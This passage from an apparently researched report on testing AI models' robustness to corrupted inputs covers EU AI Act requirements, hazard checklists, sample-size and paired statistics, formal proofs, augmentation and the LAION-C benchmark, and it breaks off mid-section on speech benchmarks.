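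Refusal can take different forms in other products. A speech recogniser that receives a burst of noise should return nothing, or mark the gap, instead of inventing a sentence. A banking assistant can repeat the amount and ask for confirmation before it sends money. This protects the customer even when a mistyped number looks normal and the model reads it correctly with high confidence.

### What the EU AI Act requires

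The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle (*Article 15*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). High-risk systems include some used in healthcare, education, employment and law enforcement. Providers, the companies that develop the systems or put them on the market, must state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use.

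Article 15 also requires the systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its surroundings. Noisy recordings and foggy photographs seem to fall under this requirement. A separate paragraph covers attackers, including those who use adversarial perturbations. The article doesn't set a minimum accuracy or a maximum drop in performance, and it doesn't list corruptions to test. It directs the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

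Recital 75, part of the Act's introductory text, comes closest to the refusal rule. It suggests that technical solutions may include a way for a system to interrupt its operation safely outside certain limits. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency, quotes this passage in a non-binding guide and concludes that a system must be able to stop in a controlled way if its robustness cannot be guaranteed.

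In one example test from AESIA's guide, an insulin pump's dose must stay within the manufacturer's recommended limits, which are fixed and don't depend on performance with clean inputs. For a program that detects false reports, the guide suggests replacing 5% of the words at random to see how the classification responds. Somebody has to check the altered texts, since a random replacement can reverse their meaning.

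These duties do not apply yet. The general starting date was 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. A system already on the market before its date is exempt until its design changes significantly, except that providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. One reason stated in the regulation for the delay is the late arrival of technical standards.

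### The missing robustness standard

Standards are supposed to turn the general duty into something engineers can test. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write them, and the European Commission then reviews them. If the Commission finds that a standard reflects the law and lists it in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard can presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirement. The Commission's *General FAQ* calls this a "presumption of conformity".

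The standard for Article 15 was going to be prEN 18229-2, "Accuracy and robustness" ("pr" marks a draft). In December 2025, AESIA's guide still described it as the future basis for assessing both. A comment period on it closed on 6 January 2026, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a record from the Serbian standards body ISS. But by July 2026, *AI Act and Standardization*, a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, listed prEN 18229-2 as "Transparency", with no part on accuracy or robustness.

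Robustness is now Part 5 of the series. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project record from the German standards body DIN, gives 4 August 2026 as the project's starting date and lists no draft. Accuracy is now Part 4, and DIN gives it the same starting date. DIN still lists Part 2 as "Accuracy and robustness", with a draft dated January 2027, but the description is about transparency, so anyone looking for the old draft can easily be misled.

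In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted special measures to have the key standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. They look unable to meet that target for robustness. The new project started only 16 months before the first high-risk duties apply, and in that time the standards bodies have to write, consult on and approve the text, and the Commission has to review it.

Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, criticise Article 15 for setting general objectives without metrics or thresholds for acceptable performance. They want providers to specify which aspect of performance must remain stable and which changes the system must withstand. The choice of aspect matters because some mistakes are more serious than others. A video filter for children should rarely let a harmful video through, even if it blocks many harmless ones, whereas a shop may accept false alarms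 from a system that catches most shoplifters. In both cases, average accuracy could stay the same while the more serious mistake became more common.

A single legal threshold would not solve this. In *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, Bisconti and Galisai (2026) argue that a general standard cannot set thresholds that suit every sector, since a miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation could be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They propose that general standards define the tests, such as measuring calibration and adding noise to inputs, and that sector profiles set the pass marks. Tamponi and colleagues propose a similar division, with general standards for shared principles and terms and more specific ones for each field.

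This seems a sensible way to divide the work, but the new parts may cover only the general half. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the planned accuracy standard as not specific to any sector. If the robustness part is the same, a hospital's supplier could have an official method for testing a scanner program on noisy images but still have to decide how many extra missed tumours are too many.

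## Choosing test conditions and sample sizes

A robustness score depends on which corruptions the tester includes and how many inputs are tested with each. The 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C are convenient, but Hendrycks and Dietterich did not choose them for any particular camera. For a product, it makes more sense to start with the conditions the model will face in use.

### From the place of use to a list of tests

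Under guidance from the University of York, test results should be relevant to the system's context. In *Verification of the learned model*, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson consider robustness to weather more meaningful for a self-driving car than robustness to image contrast. Engineers can find out how often a car will encounter fog and make it slow down when it does, but nobody knows how often its images will have a contrast setting of 0.4. Contrast is still worth testing because fog lowers it, but the tester should be able to say which kind of fog each setting represents.

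Chemical engineers use a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, to work out what might go wrong in a plant. They divide the plant into parts, list the properties of each part, and combine every property with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "part of". For each combination, they ask what it could mean in practice and what harm it could do. Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues applied this method to computer vision in *CV-HAZOP* (2015), following the light from its source, through the air and off the objects, into the camera and the program that analyses the picture. Their 52 properties and 17 guide words gave 884 combinations, which took a year to consider. Some combinations had several meanings and others had none, and the final checklist had 947 entries.

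Here is how a few guide words might apply to an invented camera that reads parcel labels on a conveyor belt:

| Part | Guide word | Meaning in the warehouse | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light source | Less | A lamp above the belt fails | Darken the picture |
| Air | More | Dust hangs in the air | Add haze |
| Object | Part of | Tape covers part of the label | Cover strips of the label |
| Object | Faster | The belt speeds up | Blur along the belt's direction |
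| Camera optics | Other than | The lens slips out of focus | Add defocus blur |
| Camera electronics | Less | The exposure is too short | Darken the picture and add noise |

The place of use helps determine which corruptions to test. For a camera that photographs parcels on an indoor conveyor belt, the tester can leave out snow and frost. The place of use can also determine how severe a corruption should be. If the belt moves at 2 metres per second and the exposure lasts 1/200 of a second, a parcel moves 10 mm during the exposure. The tester can calculate the blur from that distance instead of picking a preset severity such as level 3.

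Zendel and colleagues tried their checklist on stereo vision, in which a program works out distances from two cameras. Six experts judged 289 of the checklist's 947 entries relevant. Three popular test sets contained only a minority of these hazards. KITTI, a set of street scenes, contained 76, or about 26%, and two indoor sets contained 57 and 34. Good results on any of these sets therefore wouldn't show how a program handles most of the relevant hazards. Six stereo programs made between 1.05 and 2.23 times as many errors in the hazardous areas as in the pictures as a whole.

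Murschitz (2018) reports in *Testing robustness of Computer Vision* that the checklist later grew to about 1,500 entries. When Hu and colleagues used it to choose transformations for their experiments with people, they kept 954 of 1,470 entries. They dropped those about the program itself, the number of cameras, and anything that happens over time, because altering a single picture cannot represent them. A flickering lamp, for example, is still a hazard, but testing for it requires video.

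Next, they collected 50 transformations from existing software. Of these, 45 matched a hazard on the checklist, and 31 of those could also vary continuously in strength. Several of the 31 represented the same checklist entry, and keeping one per entry left eight. By that count, existing software covered less than 1% of the 954 hazards. Many of the remaining hazards are probably rare or overlap, and few testers could try them all. Testers who start from the checklist can choose among them by ranking hazards by how often they occur and how much harm they do. If they start from the software instead, they will tend to test what is easy to program.

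No checklist of test conditions is complete. The draft third part of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), a series of international standards, recommends breaking down the intended conditions of use at the start of a project. It also describes using failures in the field to identify new kinds of test. If the parcel camera keeps misreading labels under shiny film, testers should add glare to the list. The same approach works for sound. For a German speech recogniser, the draft's examples include distant background voices, a poor microphone and damaged audio files.

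### Corruptions that occur together

A failed lamp and a fast belt can affect the same parcel, so a tester may also want to combine corruptions. The number of tests grows quickly. Testing ten corruptions one at a time at three severities takes 30 tests. The ten corruptions form 45 pairs, each with 3 × 3 = 9 combinations of severity, so testing every pair adds 405 tests. With 869 questions per test, the 435 tests require 378,015 answers from the model. Testing triples would add another 3,240 tests.

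The order in which changes are applied also matters, because blurring a noisy picture smooths the noise away, while noise added after blurring remains. *TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) counts 216 combinations of three changes with six levels each (including "none"), or 916 if every order is a separate test. Testers can usually follow the order in which the changes physically occur, which is dust, lens blur, sensor noise and then compression.

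It would save a lot of work if the effect of a pair followed from its two single effects. If two corruptions act independently, each keeps the same share of right answers whether or not the other is present, so

$$r_{ab}\approx\frac{r_a\,r_b}{r_0}$$

where $r_0$ is clean accuracy, $r_a$ and $r_b$ are the accuracies under each corruption, and $r_{ab}$ is the accuracy under both. If a model scores 90% on clean pictures, 81% with blur and 72% in the dark, the prediction for dark, blurred pictures is 64.8%. (Arif and colleagues leave out $r_0$, which makes little difference when clean accuracy is close to 100%.)

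Predicting the combined effect of two corruptions from their separate effects can go badly wrong if a model has two clues and needs only one. Suppose it can recognise a stop sign from either its shape or its lettering. Blur removes the lettering and a branch hides the shape. Neither does any harm alone, but together they make the sign unrecognisable.

Arif and colleagues therefore ran all the single tests and all the pairs, and trained a small program on the results to predict the combined effect of three or four changes. They tried this on five models, covering handwritten digits, small photographs, street scenes, traffic signs and pairs of questions. They report an overall error of less than 7% and between 60% and 80% fewer model runs. The error reached 10.9 percentage points on one task when all three changes were at level 3 or above. The predictions are accurate enough for choosing which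 combinations to run, but too rough for deciding whether a model meets a limit of, say, a 5-point loss. Because the program was trained on pairs as well as single tests, the experiment doesn't show that single tests are enough.

A much worse example comes from *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), which tests programs that control a simulated robot arm while changing the scene, the camera and the robot itself. Five of these programs succeeded in 70% to 99% of attempts under each of four single changes, but in only 9% to 13% under three combinations of those changes. One of the five, Cosmos Policy, succeeded in 12.9% of attempts under a pair of changes for which the formula predicts 89%.

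It is a little odd that all five programs scored close to one in eight on all three combinations, because the test has eight tasks and a program that always completed one and failed the rest would score exactly that. The combinations may just be very hard, but a fault in how the simulator combines the changes could produce the same pattern. Two other pairs lowered the success of another program, π0.5, to 22.9% and 17.5%, so the problem is probably not confined to those scenes. These combinations change a robot's whole task, and the effect of blur plus noise in a photograph may be more predictable.

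A search program can look for the combinations of changes that matter. *TESTNAV* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) searched for cases where a model loses a lot of accuracy although the input still closely resembles the original. Four kinds of change at six levels each gave 1,296 combinations. The best cases involved one to four changes at once, so testing changes only singly or in pairs would have missed some. The search reduced the amount of testing modestly, needing between 36% and 89% of the combinations to find the full set.

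For most products, the sensible compromise is to test each corruption alone and then test the pairs that occur together in practice. If only six of the 45 pairs can occur in the warehouse, testing only those pairs adds 54 tests instead of 405. Testing a few combinations of three would show whether they cause failures that the pairs don't reveal.

### What 300 successes show

Suppose a sign reader makes no mistakes on 300 foggy photographs. Its true failure rate may still not be zero. If the rate were 1%, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. In general, the upper bound $p$ after $n$ trials without a failure is

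$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

To lower the bound to 0.1%, the tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. One failure in 300 trials raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

This works only if the trials are independent and resemble the conditions of use. A tester who adds 30 kinds of fog to each of 10 photographs also has 300 pictures, but if the model can read a sign in one kind of fog, it can probably read it in the others. In the worst case, the 300 pictures count as only 10 independent trials, and the upper bound is 26%.

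The same problem affects margins of error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) deals with it by resampling whole questions. A program draws questions at random, with repeats allowed, keeps all versions of each question together, and recalculates the score. After many rounds, the spread of the scores gives the margin. The paper also cites research that found standard errors from typical language-model evaluations to be 40% to 60% too small.

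### Measuring a one-point drop

The usual 95% margin of error for an accuracy $A$ on $n$ independent questions is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{n}}$$

The 95% margin of error for 88% accuracy on 869 questions, the size of the MMBench sample in *VLM-RobustBench*, is 2.2 percentage points. Suppose the model scores 87% on blurred pictures. If the two scores are treated as if they came from separate sets of questions, the 1-point drop has a margin of 3.1 points, so it could easily be chance.

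But the model answered the same questions both times. Most of the margin comes from the luck of which questions are in the test, and a hard question is hard with or without blur. A paired comparison removes that luck by looking only at the questions where the result changed. If $b$ answers went from right to wrong and $c$ from wrong to right, the drop is $(b-c)/n$ and its margin is

$$\text{margin}=\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

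The variance under the square root follows from a derivation in *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026). These invented results all have the same drop, from 765 right answers to 756:

| Comparison | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Drop (points) | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | not used | not used | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| Paired, few changes | 12 | 3 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Paired, many changes | 60 | 51 | 1.0 | 2.4 |

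Pairing helps most when few answers change. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired results, calculates the probability that a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as the one observed. If 12 answers change from right to wrong and 3 from wrong to right, the probability is 3.5%, so the drop in accuracy is probably real. If the counts are 60 and 51, it is about 45%, so there is no good evidence of a drop.

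Larger test sets give smaller margins of error. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), which compares prompts for classifying scanned documents, could measure paired differences to within about 0.35 points on 38,377 documents, but only to within 1.2 to 2.4 points on 1,001. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) also recommends paired comparisons for language models. In *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026), McNemar's test, which is a paired test, detected a net change of only 1.8 points in one model's answers about breast density.

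Some models answer the same question differently from run to run, which adds noise that pairing can't remove. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives an example with 164 questions where the standard error of a paired comparison is 4 points. Averaging over several answers to each question cuts it to 1 or 2 points.

The tester can use the same quantities to choose the number of questions in advance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of $\Delta$, the test needs roughly

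$$n\approx\frac{7.8\,q}{\Delta^2}$$

questions, where $q$ is the share of questions on which the result changes. For a drop of 1 point, that is about 1,350 questions if the changes are as rare as in the second row of the table, and about 10,000 if they are as common as in the third. A small pilot test can supply $q$.

Failing to detect a drop does not show that the model is robust, because a small enough test will never detect one. If the limit is a loss of 2 points, the whole margin of error around the measured drop should lie below 2 points. The model with few changes passes because its drop could be at most 1.9 points, but the model with many changes does not, since its drop could be as large as 3.4 points.

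### Why the worst result looks worse than it is

*VLM-RobustBench* reports the largest of each model's 133 measured drops. Each measurement includes some random error, and a drop inflated by that error is more likely to be the largest. *Valuing Winners* (2026) gives the general result that the largest of several unbiased estimates is, on average, at least as large as the largest true value.

The size of the exaggeration depends on how close the true values are to each other. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives it as $\sigma m_N$ when all the true values are equal and the errors are independent, where $\sigma$ is the standard error of each estimate and $m_N$ is the average maximum of $N$ standard normal random numbers. For 133 numbers, $m_N$ is about 2.6. With the paired results above, the worst drop would look about 1.2 points too large if few answers change and 3.2 points too large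 if many do.

In practice the true drops differ, and the errors are correlated because every test uses the same questions and the same clean score. Enlarging the picture causes a loss of around 30 points, and few other drops are close to that size, so the figure is probably not much exaggerated. The bias matters more on MMMU-Pro, where the models' worst drops were between 5.6 and 14.5 points and were measured on only 532 questions.

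Overstating how badly a model does in its worst condition can mislead developers. If they change the model and repeat only that test on new questions, the score will tend to improve even if the change did nothing. The simplest remedy is to find the worst few conditions on one set of questions and measure them again on another. *VLM-RobustBench* used a 20% sample of MMBench, which leaves about 3,500 questions for the second measurement. If there are no spare questions, *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) offers a statistical correction that accounts for how the result was selected.

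Running many tests also produces false alarms. If none of 133 corruptions had any effect, about seven would still look significant at the usual 5% threshold. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests solves this but makes small drops harder to detect. For example, the drop with 12 answers lost and 3 gained would no longer be significant.

### Proving that an answer cannot change

A model that passes at every brightness level tested could still fail at a level in between. A formal proof can rule out such failures within a defined range. The second part of the ISO/IEC robustness series (2023) describes three steps: write the network as a mathematical model, state the requirement mathematically, and apply a method that returns a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion.

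One such method calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. Take a photograph of a stop sign that a program brightens by adding $b$ to every pixel, where $b$ is anything from 0 to 0.3 on a scale from black (0) to white (1). Assume that no pixel reaches white. Inside a tiny invented network, two units respond to the photograph with the values

$$h_1=\max(0,\;2b-0.2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\;0.4-2b)$$

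and the lead of "stop" over the next-best label is $h_1+h_2-0.15$. The answer stays the same as long as the lead is positive.

Over the whole range of $b$, each unit lies between 0 and 0.4. The method adds the two lowest values and gets a minimum lead of −0.15, which doesn't prove that the answer stays the same. This minimum is too low because the two units are never both 0 for the same $b$. Splitting the range gives a tighter bound. For $b$ from 0 to 0.1, $h_2$ is at least 0.2, so the lead is at least 0.05. For $b$ from 0.2 to 0.3, $h_1$ is at least 0.2, so the lead is again at least 0.05. Between 0.1 and 0.2, the method needs five smaller steps, each of which gives a lead of at least 0.01. These seven calculations cover every brightness in the range, so the answer can't change.

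If the last number in the formula were 0.25 instead of 0.15, the lead would be positive at both ends of the range but −0.05 in the middle. A tester who tried only the original and the brightest version would miss this failure, but the method would find it as a counterexample once it tried a brightness in the middle.

Brightness is an easy case because a single number describes the change. Noise can change every pixel separately, and a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Splitting each value's range once would give $2^{3072}$ cases. The ranges also tend to widen from layer to layer, so in a large network they often become too wide to prove anything. More sophisticated methods track how the units depend on each other, but ISO/IEC warn that formal methods can have trouble with scale. Vision-language models with billions of parameters are far too large for such proofs to be practical,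 except perhaps for very narrow ranges of change.

The proof also covers only one photograph. If a tester proves the answer stable for 930 of 1,000 photographs, 93% is still an estimate for new photographs, with a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points. A proof of stability also doesn't show that the answer is correct.

### Trying the model in the field

Statistical tests and proofs cover only the corruptions that somebody thought to include. A field trial runs the model where it will be used, so it can reveal problems that nobody listed. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, a 2020 paper on perception in safety-critical systems, calls for random collection of field data. It also points out that tests on artificial data are reliable only if somebody has shown that the data adequately represent real data.

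Random collection is slow for rare conditions. If 1% of a car's photographs show dense fog, a tester needs about 30,000 photographs to get 300 foggy ones, and somebody has to label those. The tester can look for fog deliberately, but must then give those photographs less weight when calculating the overall failure rate. A field trial also rarely provides a clear version of the same foggy scene, so the tester usually can't compare the model's results on paired images. Field trials are good for finding conditions the tester has missed and for estimating overall failure rates, while controlled tests are better for measuring the effect of one corruption.

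### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

These kinds of evidence roughly match the divisions in the ISO/IEC 24029 series. Part 1, a technical report (ISO/IEC, 2021), gives an overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods, and classes field trials as empirical. Part 2, from 2023, covers formal methods. Part 3, on statistical methods, is a draft dated 8 December 2025. By June 2026, ISO/IEC had closed the vote on it but had not published it as a standard.

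The draft requires developers to describe where the system will be used and to justify their choice of test data. They must test each kind of change separately where possible, and then test meaningful combinations. The draft also recommends retesting if developers quantise the network for a particular device. After release, developers must keep collecting representative data and checking it against the same thresholds, more often where the risks are higher.

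Developers must set those thresholds before the assessment, so they can't choose a limit that their model happens to meet. But the draft gives no threshold values or minimum sample sizes. Under its rule for performance drops, a system counts as robust if the measured drop is below the threshold, regardless of the margin of error. With a limit of 2 points, both paired examples above would pass, including the one whose true drop could be 3.4 points. A buyer who receives such a result should also ask for the number of independent inputs and the margin of error.

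## Corruptions the model has already seen in training

If a conveyor belt blurs the labels on parcels, the developer of the camera that reads them can add the same blur to the training photographs. The model will then probably read blurred labels better, but its score on them becomes a poor guide to how well it would handle corruption missing from its training data, such as the distortion from a cracked lens.

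People often use a single corruption score to judge both whether a model works on a particular kind of damage, such as blur, and whether it can cope with unfamiliar damage. The first requires a test on new photographs with the blur the model will meet in use, and it doesn't matter if the model has trained on blur. The second requires a test on a kind of damage that was not in the training data. Suppose two models each read 80% of blurred labels, and only one of them trained on blur. They are equally good for a warehouse where blur is the only problem. If scratches are likely too, the model that did not train on blur is probably the safer choice, because it has already coped with one unfamiliar kind of damage. A test on scratched labels would be better evidence than either score.

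### Training on altered copies

Training on altered copies of the data is called data augmentation. A program makes a random change to each training picture, such as a small rotation or a shift in colour, and keeps the label. The model trains on many versions of the same picture and learns to give them all the same label. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes augmentation as a dominant approach to making models robust to corruption.

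Training on some corruptions can help a model with those corruptions but do little for others. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), networks trained on eight kinds of distortion recognised objects well under all eight. On a kind of noise they had not trained on, their accuracy was only 11% to 14%, not far above guessing. Even a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, did little better than guessing on uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount.

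Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, looked for a way to predict which corruptions a given kind of training would help with. They took nine simple image edits, five to geometry and four to colour, and made a training scheme from each of the 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations. They trained a small network with each scheme on CIFAR-10 and measured its errors on 15 corruptions.

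They also measured how closely each scheme resembled each corruption. A separate network turns a picture $x$ into a list of numbers, $\hat f(x)$, just before it chooses a label. The effect of a change $t$ is the average difference it makes to those numbers:

$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big]$$

The distance between a training scheme and a corruption is then

$$d=\min_{a\in A}\big\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]\big\|$$

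where $A$ is a set of 100,000 random alterations from the scheme and $\mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]$ is the average effect of the corruption. The distance is small if even one of the alterations resembles the corruption.

For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between error and the corruption's distance from the training alterations was above 0.6, so training helped most on corruptions that resembled the alterations. For example, sideways shifts reduced errors on motion blur because the program sometimes overlays several shifted copies of a picture, which looks like blur. ImageNet-C's rule against training on its corruptions allows this because motion blur itself is not one of the alterations.

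The formula uses the closest alteration instead of the average one because a model can learn to handle a corruption that is rare in its training data. When Mintun and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, errors on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training pictures contained it.

To test dissimilar corruptions, they wrote 30 new ones and kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C, including sparkles, wave patterns and a checkerboard of hidden squares. They set the strength so that a ResNet-50 with ordinary training made about as many errors on the new corruptions as on ImageNet-C. The last column below shows each method's improvement over ordinary training on the new corruptions, divided by its improvement on ImageNet-C.

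| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C (%) | Error on new corruptions (%) | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 65% |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 60% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 13% |
| ANT | 48.8 | 53.9 | 41% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 55% |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of a picture, perform equally well on ImageNet-C. On the new corruptions, AugMix is 4 points better, and Patch Gaussian loses most of its advantage over ordinary training. Five other networks that did not rely mainly on augmentation had no consistent rise in errors, so the new corruptions are probably not just harder.

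The new benchmark's results also depend on which corruptions it includes. Without two of the ten, AutoAugment's error would be 57.3% and Patch Gaussian's 57.2%, almost the same as the 57.4% for ordinary training. Mintun and colleagues point out that ImageNet-C's 15 kinds of corruption are a tiny test set. They recommend holding back some dissimilar kinds until the final test, as testers do with photographs.

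### Blur and noise in web images

Many vision models now train on hundreds of millions of pictures from the web, and nobody has a full list of the damage in them, whereas a developer who uses augmentation knows which alterations the program made. Li and colleagues, who built the LAION-C benchmark, searched one such collection, LAION-400M, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms, and easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage.

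They also compared whole sets of images using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is larger when a network's features for two sets differ more. The distance from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for LAION-C. They cite models' lower scores on LAION-C as further evidence that it is less familiar. This is weaker support, because they set the top level of each distortion so that either people or a standard model could only guess. Such images would be hard even if the distortion were familiar.

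None of this proves that exposure to blurred pictures caused the good scores on ImageNet-C. The best evidence on causes concerns drawings. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) trained CLIP on 57 million web photographs after filtering out drawings, paintings and similar pictures. This model correctly labelled 17.8% of such pictures, compared with 39.6% for one trained on 57 million random web images. The model trained only on photographs did slightly better on photographs.

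In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and Rusak (2023) removed only the training images most similar to the test images, and CLIP's overall performance stayed high. Seeing the same kind of image in training therefore seems to matter more than seeing near-copies of the test images. The equivalent experiment for corruptions would be to train a model without blurred photographs and test it on blur.

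However, seeing a type of corruption in training is not enough to make a model handle it well. CLIP was trained on pictures from the web, where JPEG files are common, but in *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* it labelled only 33.5% of ImageNet-C's JPEG-compressed pictures correctly. Most web pictures are probably much less compressed than the most compressed ones in the benchmark.

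### Six artificial distortions

Li and colleagues wanted image corruptions that would be rare even on the web. They took 4,368 ImageNet photographs in 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat and chair, and applied six distortions at five levels each, which gave 131,040 test images. They tested 58 vision models, from small ResNets to large models trained on web images, and ran GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a sample.

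For comparison, 19 university students classified distorted pictures in a darkened room. Each student saw 600 pictures, each for 2.5 seconds, which gave 11,400 answers in total. The table shows accuracy averaged over the five levels, with the highest score among the models that Li and colleagues list individually. Guessing would give an accuracy of about 6%.

| Distortion | What the program does | Best person (%) | Best model (%) |
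|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with another picture of similar colour | 58.0 | 53.6 |
| Glitched | Shifts strips of the picture and its colour channels | 78.7 | 78.2 |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture as short, bent line segments | 55.3 | 58.2 |
| Geometric shapes | Covers it with squares, circles and stars | 40.4 | 81.0 |
| Stickers | Covers it with small patches of other photographs | 35.7 | 53.4 |
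| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares | 63.4 | 98.6 |

The best single model, a large version of EVA, averaged 67.5% over the six distortions. GPT-4o averaged 54.1%, Gemini 50.2% and a ResNet-50 19.9%. People averaged 47.0%. The 55.2% that Li and colleagues give for the "best human observer" is the average of the best human scores on each distortion. No one person achieved it, because each student saw only two distortions.

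The best models did about as well as the best people on the first three distortions and far better on the other three. EVA had trained by filling in hidden parts of pictures, which may have helped when shapes or stickers covered the object. Models may also have used the background. At the highest level, stickers hid about 92% of the object on average, so a model might recognise a boat mainly from the water around it, a cue that is missing when the boat is on a trailer.

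### Training on the test distortions

Low scores could mean that the distortions had destroyed the information needed to recognise the object. To check, Li and colleagues fine-tuned one large model, a Vision Transformer, on more than 336,000 other ImageNet pictures with the same six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics, from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers. On vertical lines at the highest level, it rose from 19.4% to 90.0%. Accuracy on clean pictures fell only slightly, from 99.8% to 99.2%.

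Most of the information was therefore still in the pictures. Li and colleagues treat the fine-tuned scores as an upper bound for models that haven't trained on the distortions, but a different model without that training scored 98.6% on the luminance checkerboard, above the fine-tuned model's 97.8%.

The experiment also shows how easily training can spoil a test of unfamiliar distortions. The fine-tuned model would beat every other listed model on LAION-C by a wide margin, but the experiment gives no evidence that it would handle a seventh distortion any better. Li and colleagues ask developers not to train on LAION-C except for analysis, but the images are public and may still end up in a future dataset collected from the web.

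### Do models and people make the same mistakes?

Two observers can have the same accuracy but fail on different pictures. Li and colleagues compared their mistakes with a measure called error consistency:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_{\text{obs}}-p_{\text{exp}}}{1-p_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of pictures on which both observers are right or both are wrong, and $p_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their mistakes were unrelated. If a person and a model are each right half the time, they would match on 50% of pictures by chance. If they actually match on 70%, $\kappa$ is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. A value of 1 means they fail on exactly the same pictures.

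On LAION-C, error consistency ($\kappa$) between people and models was no higher than about 0.45. Li and colleagues conclude that the models have become more accurate without becoming more like people. This may be right, but a difference in accuracy also lowers $\kappa$, as Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) explain in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. On the luminance checkerboard, EVA classified 97.2% of pictures correctly and people 53.1%. Even if people had failed on every picture that EVA failed on, $\kappa$ would have been only about 0.06.

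LAION-C also has only one person's answer for each picture, so it cannot show how well people agree with each other. Klein and colleagues reanalysed an older set of distorted pictures that several people had judged. They found that people agreed more with each other than with models, and that many of the differences between individual models were too small to be reliable. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) used the same older pictures and found that no model came close to the agreement between people, though vision-language models were the most consistently human-like. Both results support LAION-C's conclusion, although they come from different pictures.

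### The case for distortions that nobody meets

The distortions in LAION-C are highly artificial, as Li and colleagues accept. One is a mosaic of other photographs, which no camera produces, and a company choosing a model for foggy roads would learn more by testing it on foggy images. Li and colleagues argue, however, that web-trained models have probably seen every realistic corruption, so an unfamiliar one has to be artificial. They see the benchmark as a stand-in for whatever unexpected input a model meets in use, and they chose distortions that test general abilities, such as recognising a partly hidden object or adjusting to uneven light.

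This is a good argument for using LAION-C in research, but a weak one for relying on it to approve a product. Mintun and colleagues found that success on one set of corruptions often carries over poorly to dissimilar ones, and this could apply to LAION-C. For example, a model that recognizes objects covered by stickers may still fail in glare. Unfamiliarity is also a matter of degree. Photo mosaics and glitch art exist on the web, and a model may need only a few examples to learn from them.

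LAION-C and ImageNet-C tend to rank models similarly. Among 40 models, the Kendall rank correlation between scores on the two benchmarks was 0.66, which means that the benchmarks put about 83% of pairs of models in the same order. LAION-C therefore adds some information about which model is more robust, beyond what ImageNet-C provides.

Researchers have since used the distortions for other purposes. *Back to Source* (2026), for example, uses them to test a method that adjusts a model while it is in use. There seem to be no published LAION-C scores for the leading models of late 2026, so the comparison with people still covers only models from 2024 and earlier.

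### Speech models that reproduce the answer key's mistakes

A model can also learn patterns specific to one benchmark. Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, tested 11 open speech recognisers on VoxPopuli, a benchmark of European Parliament recordings. The reference transcripts used for scoring contain many errors. For instance, they regularly leave out "thank you" when a speaker begins with "Thank you, Mr President", so a recogniser that transcribes the words correctly gets a worse word error rate (WER).

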